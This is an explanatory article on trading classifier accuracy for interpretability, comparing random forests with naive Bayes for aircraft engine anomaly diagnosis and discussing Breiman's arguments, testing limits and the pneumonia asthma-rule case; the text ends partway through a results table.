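# Trading accuracy for models people can review: random forests, simpler classifiers and fewer inputs

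## What a random forest does and what an operator must check

Aircraft engine health monitoring is the analysis of measurements from engines in service to find signs of damage before it leads to failure. Sensors record quantities such as exhaust gas temperature and the speed of the engine's core, and the aircraft sends a summary to the ground by satellite. Software on the ground compares the measurements with those of a healthy engine under the same flight conditions. Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues (2015) describe the next step at Snecma, a French engine maker, in *Interpretable Aircraft Engine Diagnostic via Expert Indicator Aggregation*. A person called the operator receives the software's output, checks each possible anomaly and makes the final decision. If the operator confirms an anomaly, the airline receives a maintenance recommendation.

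Experts tend to specialise in one subsystem of the engine, so each automatic test covers one part and the operator has to combine the results. Some results contradict each other, and some come with very low confidence. Occasionally every subsystem looks normal by itself and only a discrepancy between them points to a fault. False alarms are common because real trouble is rare. In 2013 the CFM56-7B, an engine that Snecma built with GE, had one in-flight shutdown per 500,000 flight hours. A missed sign can lead to such a shutdown or a cancelled flight. *Anomaly Detection Based on Aggregation of Indicators* (Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues, 2014) points out that a false alarm can lead an airline to remove a healthy engine. The operator must also identify the likely cause, since the recommendation has to specify the type of maintenance.

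Manufacturers now do this on a large scale. GE Aerospace's product page *Collaborative Insight* lists about 30,000 monitored engines. According to ASDNews' *CFM Advances LEAP Engine Health Monitoring* (2024), the engine maker CFM halved its false alerts over a decade, but the company credits both its monitoring system and its human support team, so the software's share is unclear.

An obvious next step is software that combines all the test results into one proposed diagnosis. Programs that combine hundreds of decision trees often do this very well, but the operator cannot follow how they reach a result. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have long disagreed about whether to give up some accuracy for a model that people can review.

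### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of several classes. In engine monitoring, a case is the recent record of one engine, and the classes are "no anomaly" and the various kinds of anomaly. The classifier's inputs are the facts it uses to choose a class. Rabenoro and colleagues used binary indicators, which are 1 if a given test is positive for the case and 0 otherwise. An expert may know that a lasting jump in exhaust temperature is a bad sign but not how long a stretch of data to examine or how strict the test should be. The software therefore runs the same test with several settings, and each version becomes a separate indicator. This quickly produces many indicators, and their experiment had 810.

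A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from training data, which are past cases with a known class. Because the rules are fitted to those cases, the classifier's scores on them overstate how well it will do on new ones, so researchers hold back other cases as test data. The usual score is accuracy, the share of cases that the classifier puts in the right class. Rabenoro and colleagues trained on 1,000 simulated signals and tested on 5,000. Their most accurate model reached 97.7 percent on the training signals and 93.5 percent on the test signals.

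Accuracy treats all errors equally, but some matter more to an operator than others. A confusion matrix shows each type of error separately, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The matrix below is for a weaker classifier from the same study. The anomalies are signals that become more erratic (variance), jump to a new level (mean) or start to drift (slope).

| True class | Predicted: no anomaly | Predicted: variance | Predicted: mean | Predicted: slope |
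|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 1,759 | 667 | 45 | 29 |
| Variance | 64 | 712 | 50 | 3 |
| Mean | 7 | 2 | 783 | 37 |
| Slope | 32 | 7 | 195 | 595 |

The accuracy is 77 percent, but the rows give more detail. The classifier missed only 4 percent of the anomalies but raised an alarm on 30 percent of the normal signals. Half of these simulated signals contain an anomaly. In a fleet where only one signal in a thousand did, the same error rates would give the operator about 300 false alarms for every real one. In the bottom row, the classifier correctly raised an alarm on 195 drifting signals but mislabelled them as jumps.

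Many classifiers give each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) measures the quality of the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two faulty engines score 3 and 1, and three healthy ones score 2, 0 and 0. The faulty engine scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a faulty and a healthy engine, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

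### From one tree to a forest

A decision tree is a sequence of conditions. The classifier starts at the top, checks one input, takes the matching branch, and continues until it reaches a leaf, the end point that assigns a class. To grow a tree, the algorithm picks the input that best separates the classes in the training data, splits the cases on it, and repeats the search within each group. A small tree is easy to read but unstable. The statistician Leo Breiman reported that removing a random 2 to 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

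*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes a method that takes advantage of that instability. A random forest is an ensemble, a model that combines the outputs of many simpler models, in this case decision trees that the algorithm builds to differ from one another.

A random forest makes its trees differ in two ways. First, it trains each tree on its own resample of the training data. With 1,000 training cases, the algorithm draws 1,000 times at random, putting each case back before the next draw. Some cases are drawn two or three times, while the chance that a given case is never drawn is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37 percent. Each tree therefore grows without roughly a third of the data. Second, the algorithm considers only a few randomly drawn inputs at each split, with a new draw every time. If it draws two of four inputs, the first split in one tree may have to use A or B and the first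 split in another C or D, even when A is the best input overall. The trees grow to full size. To classify a new case, each tree votes for a class, and the forest outputs the class with the most votes.

The left-out cases can be used to test the forest without a separate test set. For each training case, the algorithm counts only the votes of trees trained without it and compares the winning class with the true one. The share of wrong answers is the out-of-bag error, which tends to be slightly high because only about a third of the trees vote on any one case. The 97.7 percent model in the engine study was a random forest. Its out-of-bag accuracy was 92.3 percent, much closer than its training accuracy to the 93.5 percent it scored on the test signals.

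A toy forest of three trees illustrates a random forest's output. In this example, A is a jump in exhaust temperature, B is a jump in core speed, C is more erratic vibration and D is a drift in oil pressure. The engine is positive for A and C and negative for B and D.

| Tree | Output is "anomaly" if | Conditions checked for this engine | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B are both positive | A, then B | No anomaly |
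| 2 | C is positive or, failing that, D | C | Anomaly |
| 3 | D is positive or, failing that, A | D, then A | Anomaly |

The forest outputs "anomaly" by two votes to one. The jump in exhaust temperature was enough for an anomaly vote in tree 3 but not in tree 1. Checking all sixteen combinations of the four indicators shows that the forest outputs "anomaly" whenever D is positive, and also whenever A is positive together with B or C. This rule comes from combining the votes, and none of the three trees contains it on its own.

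Voting reduces error when the trees err on different cases. If each of three trees is wrong on 20 percent of cases, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two trees are. This happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent. With eleven such trees, the probability is about 1.2 percent. If all the trees erred on the same cases, adding more would leave the error rate at 20 percent.

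Real trees fall somewhere in between, since they grow from overlapping data. Breiman proved a bound for this situation:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s²

The strength of the trees, s, is the average margin by which the right class leads the next most popular class in the vote. The average correlation between trees, ρ, is high when they tend to be right and wrong on the same cases. Offering more inputs at each split can make the individual trees stronger but also makes them more alike. On a sonar dataset with 60 inputs, Breiman found that strength stopped rising at about four inputs per split, while the correlation kept rising and the error slowly rose with it.

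A forest can predict well even when its individual trees are surprisingly weak. Breiman simulated data with ten classes and 1,000 binary inputs, each carrying very little information. With ten random inputs per split, the average tree was wrong 65 percent of the time and the forest 3.0 percent, while the best possible classifier would be wrong 1.0 percent of the time. The bound on this forest's error is almost 90 percent, so it is a guide to what matters but useless as an estimate. Gains on real data are smaller and vary widely. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) compared forests with single trees on ten datasets. The error fell from 12.4 to 3.4 percent on images of letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent on diabetes data. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

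### Reviewing a decision and reviewing a model

That F covers two different needs, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. People who use a system in operation need to understand a particular output, in terms that suit their work and in the time they have. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need far more detail about how the system works, because they have to connect inputs with outputs, look for bias, and find the kinds of cases the model handles badly.

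To check one decision, the engine operator needs a short list of the findings that led to it, some idea of how much each one counted, and a pointer to the likely cause. The operator can then check the findings against the measurements. Someone who reviews the whole model before it enters service has no particular engine to look at, and needs to know what the model would do with every combination of inputs it might receive. The toy forest has sixteen possible combinations. For 810 indicators, the number of conceivable combinations has 244 digits, so the reviewer must either read the model's rules or rely on tests of a sample.

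Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, measures the work in both jobs by counting conditions. The audit load of a model is the number of conditions a reviewer must read to check all of it, counted along every path from the top of a tree to a leaf. The audit load of a decision is the number of conditions used in that case. The toy forest has a load of 15 as a model and 5 for the engine above. Random forests on twelve mostly medical datasets averaged 8,759 conditions per model. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that these counts leave out how hard each condition is to understand.

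A model's individual decisions can be easy to check even when the whole model is hard to audit. A single tree that branches fully to ten levels has 1,024 leaves. An operator can check any one decision by reading ten conditions, but an auditor who follows the path to every leaf must read 10,240. Neither can practically review a forest of several hundred such trees.

Regulators let one kind of review partly replace the other. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper also warns that just having a human "in the loop" is not enough. An operator who sees only that 280 of 400 trees voted for "anomaly" is in the loop, but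 can verify the result only by repeating the diagnosis from the measurements.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy to give up when nobody can review the most accurate model. Rabenoro and colleagues would cut the inputs and combine the rest in a simpler way until the operator can follow the result, even if the model then makes more errors. Breiman would keep the accurate model and try to understand it afterwards. Other researchers dispute that there is much of a trade-off, because they expect a small model to be as accurate as the ensemble on many problems.

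## The case for fewer inputs and a simpler model: aircraft engine monitoring

Tsirizo Rabenoro developed the case for fewer inputs as a doctoral student at Snecma, with Jérôme Lacaille of the company and the academics Marie Cottrell and Fabrice Rossi. His Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne profile page, *M. Tsirizo Rabenoro*, lists five papers and a thesis from 2014 and 2015.

Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues (2014), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Indicators Aggregation*, expected a person to keep making the final decision because the problem seemed too complex to automate fully. Rossi (2015), in *Health Monitoring*, describes the goal as a classifier that people can explain and audit, so that experts can accept or reject its decision. A random forest gives experts little basis for that choice, and the group ruled it out for operators despite its accuracy.

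Each of the 810 indicators has a simple meaning, but Rabenoro and colleagues thought it unrealistic to ask an operator to read 810 values to find out why the classifier assigned one class rather than another. They therefore favoured a smaller, simpler model "even at the expense of the classification accuracy", because they wanted to help operators rather than replace them.

### What the argument takes for granted

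The experiments test whether a few indicators and a simple classifier can be accurate enough. The argument's other premises come from the authors' knowledge of the workplace.

Operators who monitor aircraft engines will not accept a black box, a model whose reasoning they cannot see. In *A Methodology for the Diagnostic of Aircraft Engine Based on Indicators Aggregation*, Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues (2014) attribute this partly to the industrial standards of the time and to training. Operators learn to read indicators that experts have designed and to combine them on their own. A new method therefore has to be at least a "grey box", which an operator can partly follow through logical or probabilistic reasoning. This requirement is specific to one workforce, and different training could change it.

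The evidence that operators would accept the simpler classifier is weak. In *Search Strategies for Binary Feature Selection for a Naive Bayes Classifier*, Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues (2015) report that Snecma's experts accepted it as long as it used their own scores. They do not say how many experts they asked or what those experts saw. The experts who design the tests may also not be the operators who read the results.

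Rabenoro and colleagues also assumed that a single indicator is easy to understand, though they did design the indicators with that aim. A statistical test normally produces a p-value, the chance that noise alone would cause a difference at least as large as the one in the data. The group worried that operators with little statistical training would misread p-values, so they reduced each test's result to a yes or a no.

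Few people would dispute that 810 values are too many to read for each diagnosis, but a suitable limit is much less obvious. The group capped the number at 20 in one paper and 30 in another to avoid overwhelming the operator, but gave no evidence for either figure.

### From three tests to 810 indicators

The indicators come from three textbook statistical tests, each of which compares the two halves of a window, or stretch of the signal. The Mann-Whitney U test ranks all the values and checks whether one half has more of the high ranks, so it responds to a jump in level. The F-test compares how much the values vary in each half. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two distributions as a whole and can respond to a change in level or variation.

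The software runs three tests, each with three window lengths (30, 50 and about 100 observations) and three significance levels (0.005, 0.1 and 0.5), which makes 27 basic tests. The significance level is the false alarm rate that a test allows on an unchanging signal. At 0.005 the test is wrongly positive in one out of 200 comparisons, and at 0.5 in half of them.

A single positive window may be due to chance, so the software also slides the window along the signal and counts the positive results. One kind of count checks whether the test is positive in at least 10, 30 or 50 percent of all windows. Another requires the positive windows to form an unbroken run. The third requires a minimum number of positives among a few neighbouring windows, such as two out of three or four out of five. Each kind has three settings for the count and three for the window's step size, giving 27 counts for every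 basic test. The software then repeats everything on a smoothed copy of the signal. This gives 27 × (1 + 27) × 2 = 1,512 possible indicators, and the group used 810 of them.

Rabenoro and colleagues used a large number of indicators because they wanted to cover every setting that an expert might consider reasonable. They then used the data to select the best indicators, which also tunes the tests. On one simulated dataset, they found that a random forest was about three percentage points more accurate with the counts than without them.

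Turning a signal into yes-or-no indicators loses information, because nobody can reconstruct the measurements from them. Rabenoro and colleagues considered this loss minor as long as the indicators captured every way an engine can fail. But they deliberately left out a test for gradual drift, so the classifier has to recognise a drift from its effects on their three tests, which are designed for other changes.

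### The simulated signals

Real examples of early damage are scarce. Engines rarely fail, scheduled maintenance removes many early signs before anyone can record them, and experts have to label each remaining case by hand. The group therefore used simulated signals, hoping that good results would justify the cost of collecting real ones.

They generated two datasets, A and B, with 6,000 signals each. A signal is a series of 100 to 200 numbers that represents one measurement on one engine after the software has removed the effects of flight conditions. Half of the signals are pure random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Another 1,000 become more erratic, with the standard deviation rising to up to 5. A further 1,000 jump to a new level, and the last 1,000 start to drift. The change always begins in the middle 60 percent of the signal.

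Set B is the same as set A except that its jumps are half as large. In set A, about three jumps in four are larger than two standard deviations of the noise, which makes them easy to see on a graph. In set B, only about one in four is that large.

For each set, the researchers split the 5,000 test signals into ten batches of 500 to see how much the accuracy varied from batch to batch.

### The naive Bayes classifier

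A naive Bayes classifier starts with the share of each class in the training data and adjusts it for every indicator. For a class k and a case with the indicator values b₁ to bₙ, the formula is:

P(k | b) = P(k) × P(b₁ | k) × P(b₂ | k) × … × P(bₙ | k) / P(b)

The left side is the probability of class k given all the indicator values. P(k) is the share of all cases that are in class k, whatever their indicator values. Among cases in class k, P(b₁ | k) is the share whose first indicator equals b₁. The software estimates this share by counting, so if the F-test is positive for 742 of 1,000 signals with a jump, the estimate is 0.742. P(b) is the same for every class and only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

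The classifier is "naive" because it multiplies these shares as if the indicators were independent within each class. Under that assumption, among signals that contain a jump, a positive U test does not make a positive F-test more or less likely. The assumption is rarely true, but it lets the software estimate each indicator separately and lets an operator look at each one's contribution on its own.

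Rabenoro and colleagues published the estimated probabilities for the 23 indicators they selected on set A. Three of these indicators are enough for a worked example. The first is positive if the U test finds a change in two of three neighbouring windows. The second is an F-test. The third, last in their list, requires the U test to find a change in three of five neighbouring windows, with settings that make the indicator positive almost only for drifts.

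| Class | U test, 2 of 3 windows | F-test | U test, 3 of 5 windows (last in the list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.011 | 0.830 | 0 |
| Mean (jump) | 0.971 | 0.742 | 0.003 |
| Slope (drift) | 0.939 | 0.779 | 0.673 |

Suppose an engine's first two indicators are positive and the last one is negative. The probability of a negative result is 1 minus the figure in the table, so it is 0.327 for a drift. The starting shares come from the simulated signals, half of which have no anomaly, while each type of anomaly makes up a sixth.

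| Class | Calculation | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 1/2 × 0.010 × 0.021 × 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| Variance | 1/6 × 0.011 × 0.830 × 1 | 0.0015 | 0.9% |
| Mean (jump) | 1/6 × 0.971 × 0.742 × 0.997 | 0.1197 | 74.3% |
| Slope (drift) | 1/6 × 0.939 × 0.779 × 0.327 | 0.0399 | 24.7% |

The classifier would report a jump. If the last indicator were positive instead, the factor for a jump would fall from 0.997 to 0.003 and the factor for a drift would rise from 0.327 to 0.673. The probability of a drift would then be 99.6 percent.

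An operator who wants to know why the classifier preferred one class to another can divide the two formulas. P(b) cancels out, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log [P(k | b) / P(j | b)] = log [P(k) / P(j)] + log [P(b₁ | k) / P(b₁ | j)] + … + log [P(bₙ | k) / P(bₙ | j)]

Each indicator now adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence for class k over class j. In the first version of the example, the evidence for a jump over a drift is 0.03 from the U test in two of three windows, −0.05 from the F-test and 1.11 from the negative result at the end of the list. The total is about 1.10 in natural logarithms, or odds of three to one. The first two indicators hardly affect this choice, although they rule out a normal signal. Rabenoro and colleagues suggest showing the operator the indicators with the largest ratios, along with the expert scores behind them.

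Rabenoro and colleagues write that the table of probabilities gives hints that are easy to interpret but does not "explain" the decisions. An operator can see how much a positive F-test counted, but still has to look at the signal to find out whether the F-test was right about this engine.

The zeros in the table are a weakness. The last indicator was never positive for a signal with no anomaly or with a change in variance, so its estimated probability in both classes is exactly zero. When this indicator is positive, the classifier multiplies the probabilities of both classes by zero and assigns all the probability to a jump or a drift, even if the other 22 indicators are negative. The printed shares seem to come from all 3,000 normal signals, and a count of zero in 3,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,000. At that rate, a large fleet would regularly produce normal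 signals for which this indicator is positive. The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count so that no estimate is zero, but the group describes only plain counting.

### How much accuracy the simpler model lost

Rabenoro and colleagues compared the forest with naive Bayes on all 810 indicators and on a selection of them. They ranked the indicators by how much information each gave about the class, with a penalty for overlap between indicators. They then added indicators in that order and kept the number, up to 30, at which naive Bayes performed best.

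| Model | Indicators | Test accuracy, set A | Test accuracy, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 810 | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 810 | 77.2% | 73.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 23 (A), 11 (B) | 89.1% | 88.1% |

The small models were a little over four percentage points less accurate than the forest. Because the forest made few errors to begin with, this is a large relative increase in errors. On 5,000 signals from set A, the forest would make about 324 errors and the model with 23 indicators about 545, which is 68 percent more. On set B, errors would rise from 387 to about 596. Accuracy varied by only about one point between the groups of 500 test signals, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

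Rabenoro and colleagues plotted the errors by class and found that the naive Bayes classifier had trouble telling jumps from drifts, as one would expect without a test for drifts. Confusing the two is less serious than some other errors because the operator still knows that something has changed, but may look for the wrong cause. The errors for both classes dropped sharply when the 23rd indicator was added to the model. This indicator, the last in the list, distinguished a jump from a drift in the example above.

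Naive Bayes has one statistical advantage over the forest, which is that its training accuracy was a more reliable guide to its accuracy on new signals. With 23 indicators, it scored 89.6 percent on the training signals and 89.1 percent on the test signals, while the forest's score fell by four points. Rabenoro and colleagues explain that naive Bayes estimates each probability separately, and that each class has at least 250 training signals, which is plenty for that. The actual number is probably lower for the anomaly types, because the test set contains 829 of the 1,000 signals of each type, leaving 171 for training. The close match between the two naive Bayes scores suggests that this was still enough.

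### Counting the same evidence many times

Surprisingly, naive Bayes did much worse with 810 indicators than with 23. Most of the 810 repeat information already in other indicators. For example, an F-test that is positive at the 0.005 level must also be positive at 0.1 and 0.5 on the same window. Counts over neighbouring windows also overlap.

Naive Bayes counts a repeated input as new evidence. In the table of probabilities, a positive F-test is 40 times as likely for a signal with a change in variance as for a normal one. Suppose an unrelated check favours "no anomaly" by 60 to 1, and normal signals are three times as common to begin with. The odds of a change in variance are then 40/(60 × 3), which is a probability of about 18 percent, and the classifier correctly favours "no anomaly". If the inputs also include an exact copy of the F-test, the classifier multiplies by 40 twice. The probability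 rises to 90 percent and the classifier raises an alarm, although the copy adds no information about the engine.

With hundreds of overlapping indicators, the largest group of near-copies can outweigh all the others. This probably explains most of the false alarms in the confusion matrix of the full naive Bayes model, which labelled 667 of 2,500 normal signals as changes in variance. Noise that happens to trigger one F-test will often trigger many of its variants. Rabenoro and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the fact that naive Bayes "cannot weight features". It cannot learn to give ten similar indicators the combined weight of one. Near-copies affect a decision tree less, because once it has split the cases on one indicator, a second split on a near-copy separates almost nothing.

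Selection reduces the double counting but does not remove it. Of the 23 indicators for set A, 14 rely on the U test, and 13 of these behave almost identically. They are positive for at least 89 percent of jumps and drifts and for at most 7 percent of the other signals. If all 13 are positive, naive Bayes multiplies their ratios and gets odds of about 10²⁴ to 1 for a jump over a normal signal. A simulation with 6,000 signals cannot support such a figure. The strictest of the 13 indicators alone gives odds of about 2,700 to 1, and even that ratio is based on a single false positive.

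The classifier can still choose the right class when its odds are inflated, as long as the other classes have lower odds. But an operator who sees a probability of nearly 100 percent above a long list of positive indicators may conclude that many separate findings agree, when the software has measured one thing 13 times. Grouping the indicators by test would make the repetition visible, and the operator could then check whether the U tests and the F-tests agree.

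The group published two different results for the full model and explained the difference in neither paper, so it is uncertain how much double counting hurt that model. In an earlier version, from June 2014, Rabenoro and colleagues described the same two datasets and reported the same accuracy for the forest. But naive Bayes with all 810 indicators reached 86.9 percent on set A and 86.3 percent on set B, well above the 77.2 and 73.8 percent in the July paper. It raised a false alarm on about 9 percent of the normal signals in set A, compared with 30 percent in the July paper.

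Selection also looks less useful in the June results. With nine indicators, accuracy on set A was 84.5 percent, slightly below that of the full model. On set B, 13 indicators gave 89.4 percent, about three points above the full model. The poor result on set A may be due to that version's cap of 20 indicators, since the big improvement on jumps and drifts came only with the 30th. Across both versions, the small naive Bayes models were between 3 and 9 percentage points less accurate than the forest.

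### Which step costs the accuracy

The group cut the number of indicators and replaced the random forest with naive Bayes at the same time. An operator might benefit from using fewer indicators while keeping the forest, so it matters which change causes the loss of accuracy.

Rabenoro and colleagues also trained forests on the selected indicators, adding one at a time up to 100. Accuracy on test signals rose at first, then levelled off after roughly 25 to 30 indicators, so a forest with 30 would have done nearly as well as one with 810. The naive Bayes model for set A uses 23 indicators, close to that point, so most of its loss of accuracy must come from the change of classifier. The model for set B uses 11, well short of that point, so it is less clear how much of its loss comes from the classifier and how much from using fewer indicators.

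Later work also suggests that naive Bayes is the main limit on accuracy. When Rabenoro and colleagues tried better search methods on similar simulated signals, their best naive Bayes model used 122 indicators and still misclassified 11.7 percent of the test cases.

Rabenoro and colleagues had first tried keeping the random forest and using fewer indicators. They did this on a simpler version of the task, in which the classifier only had to decide whether a signal contained an anomaly, without naming the type. Accuracy levelled off at around 40 indicators, and with only ten it was close to or higher than with the full set.

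| Dataset in the two-class study | Forest with 810 indicators | Forest with 10 indicators |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| B | 80.1% | 83.1% |

Set B in this study differs from the set B in the later papers. Its signals are shorter, its noise is skewed, and 1,200 of its 3,000 normal signals contain a slow wave that simulates an imperfect correction for flight conditions. The forest with all 810 indicators classified every training signal correctly but only about 80 percent of the test signals, so it had fitted a good deal of noise, and removing indicators reduced the noise it could fit.

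A reduced forest gives the operator a short list of clear indicators and a classification, but no explanation of how the indicators led to it. Rabenoro and colleagues thought this would still give "a rough idea" of how the forest could have reached its decision. They also admitted that forests are harder to interpret than single trees, and planned to compare them with simpler classifiers.

The later switch to naive Bayes lets the operator see how the indicators lead to the verdict, which was not visible before. On set A, this switch accounts for most of the roughly 220 additional errors per 5,000 signals. Whether the benefit justifies those errors depends on how operators would use the weights, which are unreliable when 13 of the 23 indicators are near-copies. The case for showing an operator fewer inputs is therefore stronger than the case for naive Bayes.

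### What the simulations leave open

The simulations are much simpler than real engine monitoring. Operators have to combine results from several subsystems, but each simulated case is a single signal with at most one change. Rabenoro and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to study several measurements together, which would involve more complex anomalies. The classifier also identifies only the shape of a change, but recommending maintenance requires knowing its cause.

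Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of noise in the simulation. Rabenoro and colleagues generated a third dataset in which extreme values were more common, the noise level differed between signals and some of the changes were smaller. They added tests for drifts and gave the forest 2,565 indicators, but its accuracy was only 76.6 percent. The paper gives no naive Bayes result for this third dataset, which may resemble real measurements more than set A does.

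The high share of anomalies in the simulations distorts the probabilities that an operator would see. Suppose instead that only one signal in 1,000 contains an anomaly, with the three types equally common. For the engine in the worked example, with two positive indicators and a negative one, the probability of "no anomaly" then rises from 0.1 percent to about 40 percent, and the probability of a jump falls from 74 to 45 percent. Some kind of anomaly had looked almost certain, but the operator should now have serious doubts. Naive Bayes makes this distortion easy to correct because the starting shares are a separate factor in the formula.

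Rabenoro and colleagues concede that accuracy is the wrong measure for engine monitoring, and recommend one that weights each kind of error separately. They did not use such a measure themselves, so the small model's 545 errors could be more or less serious than the comparison with 324 suggests.

Data from real engines could answer some of these questions, but the group's published accuracy figures all come from simulations. The English summary of Rabenoro's thesis, which Rossi reprints, describes a tool for labelling Snecma's engine data and a plan to gather that data in one database, but it gives no accuracy figures for real engines.

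The largest gap is that the group never tested the models with operators. The case for the simpler model is that people who understand a diagnosis can reject it when it is wrong, which would make up for the model's extra errors. On set A, the small model makes 545 errors, about 221 more than the forest. Suppose that operators could correct none of the forest's errors, because they cannot follow it, and that all errors are equally serious. To match the forest alone, operators would have to correct at least 221 of the small model's errors, or about 40 percent, without overturning any correct diagnoses.

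## The case for keeping the ensemble: testing it and explaining its decisions

A manufacturer that keeps the random forest avoids the small model's extra errors, but operators and safety authorities need some other reason to trust a model they cannot follow. Supporters of ensembles point to tests of how well the model predicts and to software that explains its decisions after training.

### Accuracy before simplicity

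Breiman put accuracy first because he believed that it usually conflicts with simplicity in prediction. Forests made at least a third fewer errors than single trees on eight of the ten datasets in the comparison.

| Dataset | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Radar returns (ionosphere) | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
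| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Forests also did well against methods other than single trees, which are fairly weak competitors. Four of the ten datasets came from an earlier project that had compared 18 classifiers. The forest ranked first on all four, while the next best method had an average rank of 7.3. On the handwritten digits, however, the forest lost to a neural network that engineers had built for the task, which had an error of 5.1 percent.

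Breiman also doubted that a simple model gives people better information. Doctors like logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, because they can read the weights. On the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, logistic regression misclassified 17.4 percent. Predicting that every patient will survive gives an error of 20.6 percent, so the regression had learned little from the data. When Breiman kept only the two inputs that looked most important from their weights, the error rose to 22.9 percent, worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest with all 19 inputs had an error of 12.3 percent.

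Medical history also supports judging models by their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long removed far more breast tissue than necessary because they believed this would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed that it did not. If an opaque model makes fewer diagnostic errors than the alternatives, choosing a simpler one means more missed diseases and needless tests.

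This argument is strongest where people know little about causes. A structural engineer can calculate why a bridge will hold, so it is reasonable to expect an explanation. Aircraft engines are closer to bridges than to the human brain, because engineers know a good deal about how damage affects temperatures and speeds. Snecma's experts used that knowledge to design the indicators. Engine makers also have few faults to test on, whereas doctors can run trials on thousands of patients with a common disease.

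### What tests can establish

Testing on held-out cases works for any model, and nobody has to read a single tree.

An average over all cases can hide a group on which the model does badly. Suppose 5 percent of signals come from a new type of engine, and the forest classifies only 60 percent of those correctly. If it is right on 95.3 percent of the others, its overall accuracy is still 93.5 percent. Testers can find the problem by calculating the error separately for each engine type, airline or climate, but they have to think of the right group and have enough cases in it. With only 50 cases, a measured accuracy of 90 percent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

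Testing a model on rare faults is even harder. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one fault in 100, testers need to run it on about 300 real faults without a miss. At one in-flight shutdown per 500,000 flight hours, collecting 300 shutdowns would take 150 million flight hours. Lesser faults are more common, but experts have to label each one by hand.

Once the model is in use, engineers can keep testing it by comparing its diagnoses with what mechanics find in the workshop, and can withdraw it if it gets worse. This catches changes that the original test data could not contain, such as a new sensor, but only after the model has made some errors. The comparison is also incomplete, because when an airline repairs an engine after an alarm and the mechanics find nothing clear, nobody learns whether the engine would have failed.

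Tests on past records cannot reveal some errors. Bastani, Bastani and Kim, in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, interviewed 17 people in industry who worked with predictive models or planned to. A data scientist at a food delivery company described a model that predicted delays very well on held-out data but poorly in a live experiment. The company had measured one of the model's inputs after the delivery, so that information would not exist when someone needed a prediction. The held-out data included the same input, so testing on it could not reveal the mistake. A physician described the same failure in a hospital's early warning system.

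### The asthma rule

The best-known error of this kind comes from a project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues later explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

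Another program in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered them.

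Ordinary testing misses this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 11 percent of patients without asthma die. Patients with asthma all receive intensive care, and 5 percent of them die, but 20 percent would die if they were treated at home. The test data come from the same hospitals as the training data, so a model that predicts a 5 percent risk for asthma patients scores better than one that predicts 20 percent. Calculating the error for asthma patients alone would not reveal the problem, and neither would more data from the same hospitals, because 5 percent is the correct risk for patients who receive intensive care.

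The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern because a less accurate program had, but nobody observed the mistake in the network itself. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma input. They rejected the network because they could not find out what else was wrong with it. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

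Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It has 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9 percent died, and 46 inputs for each patient. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their own model was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and from a few pairs of inputs:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

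The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that the algorithm fits to one input, such as age, and each fⱼₖ is a coloured map for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. A doctor can look up a patient's value on every curve and map and add up the results. The final model used all 46 inputs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
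| Random forest | 0.846 |
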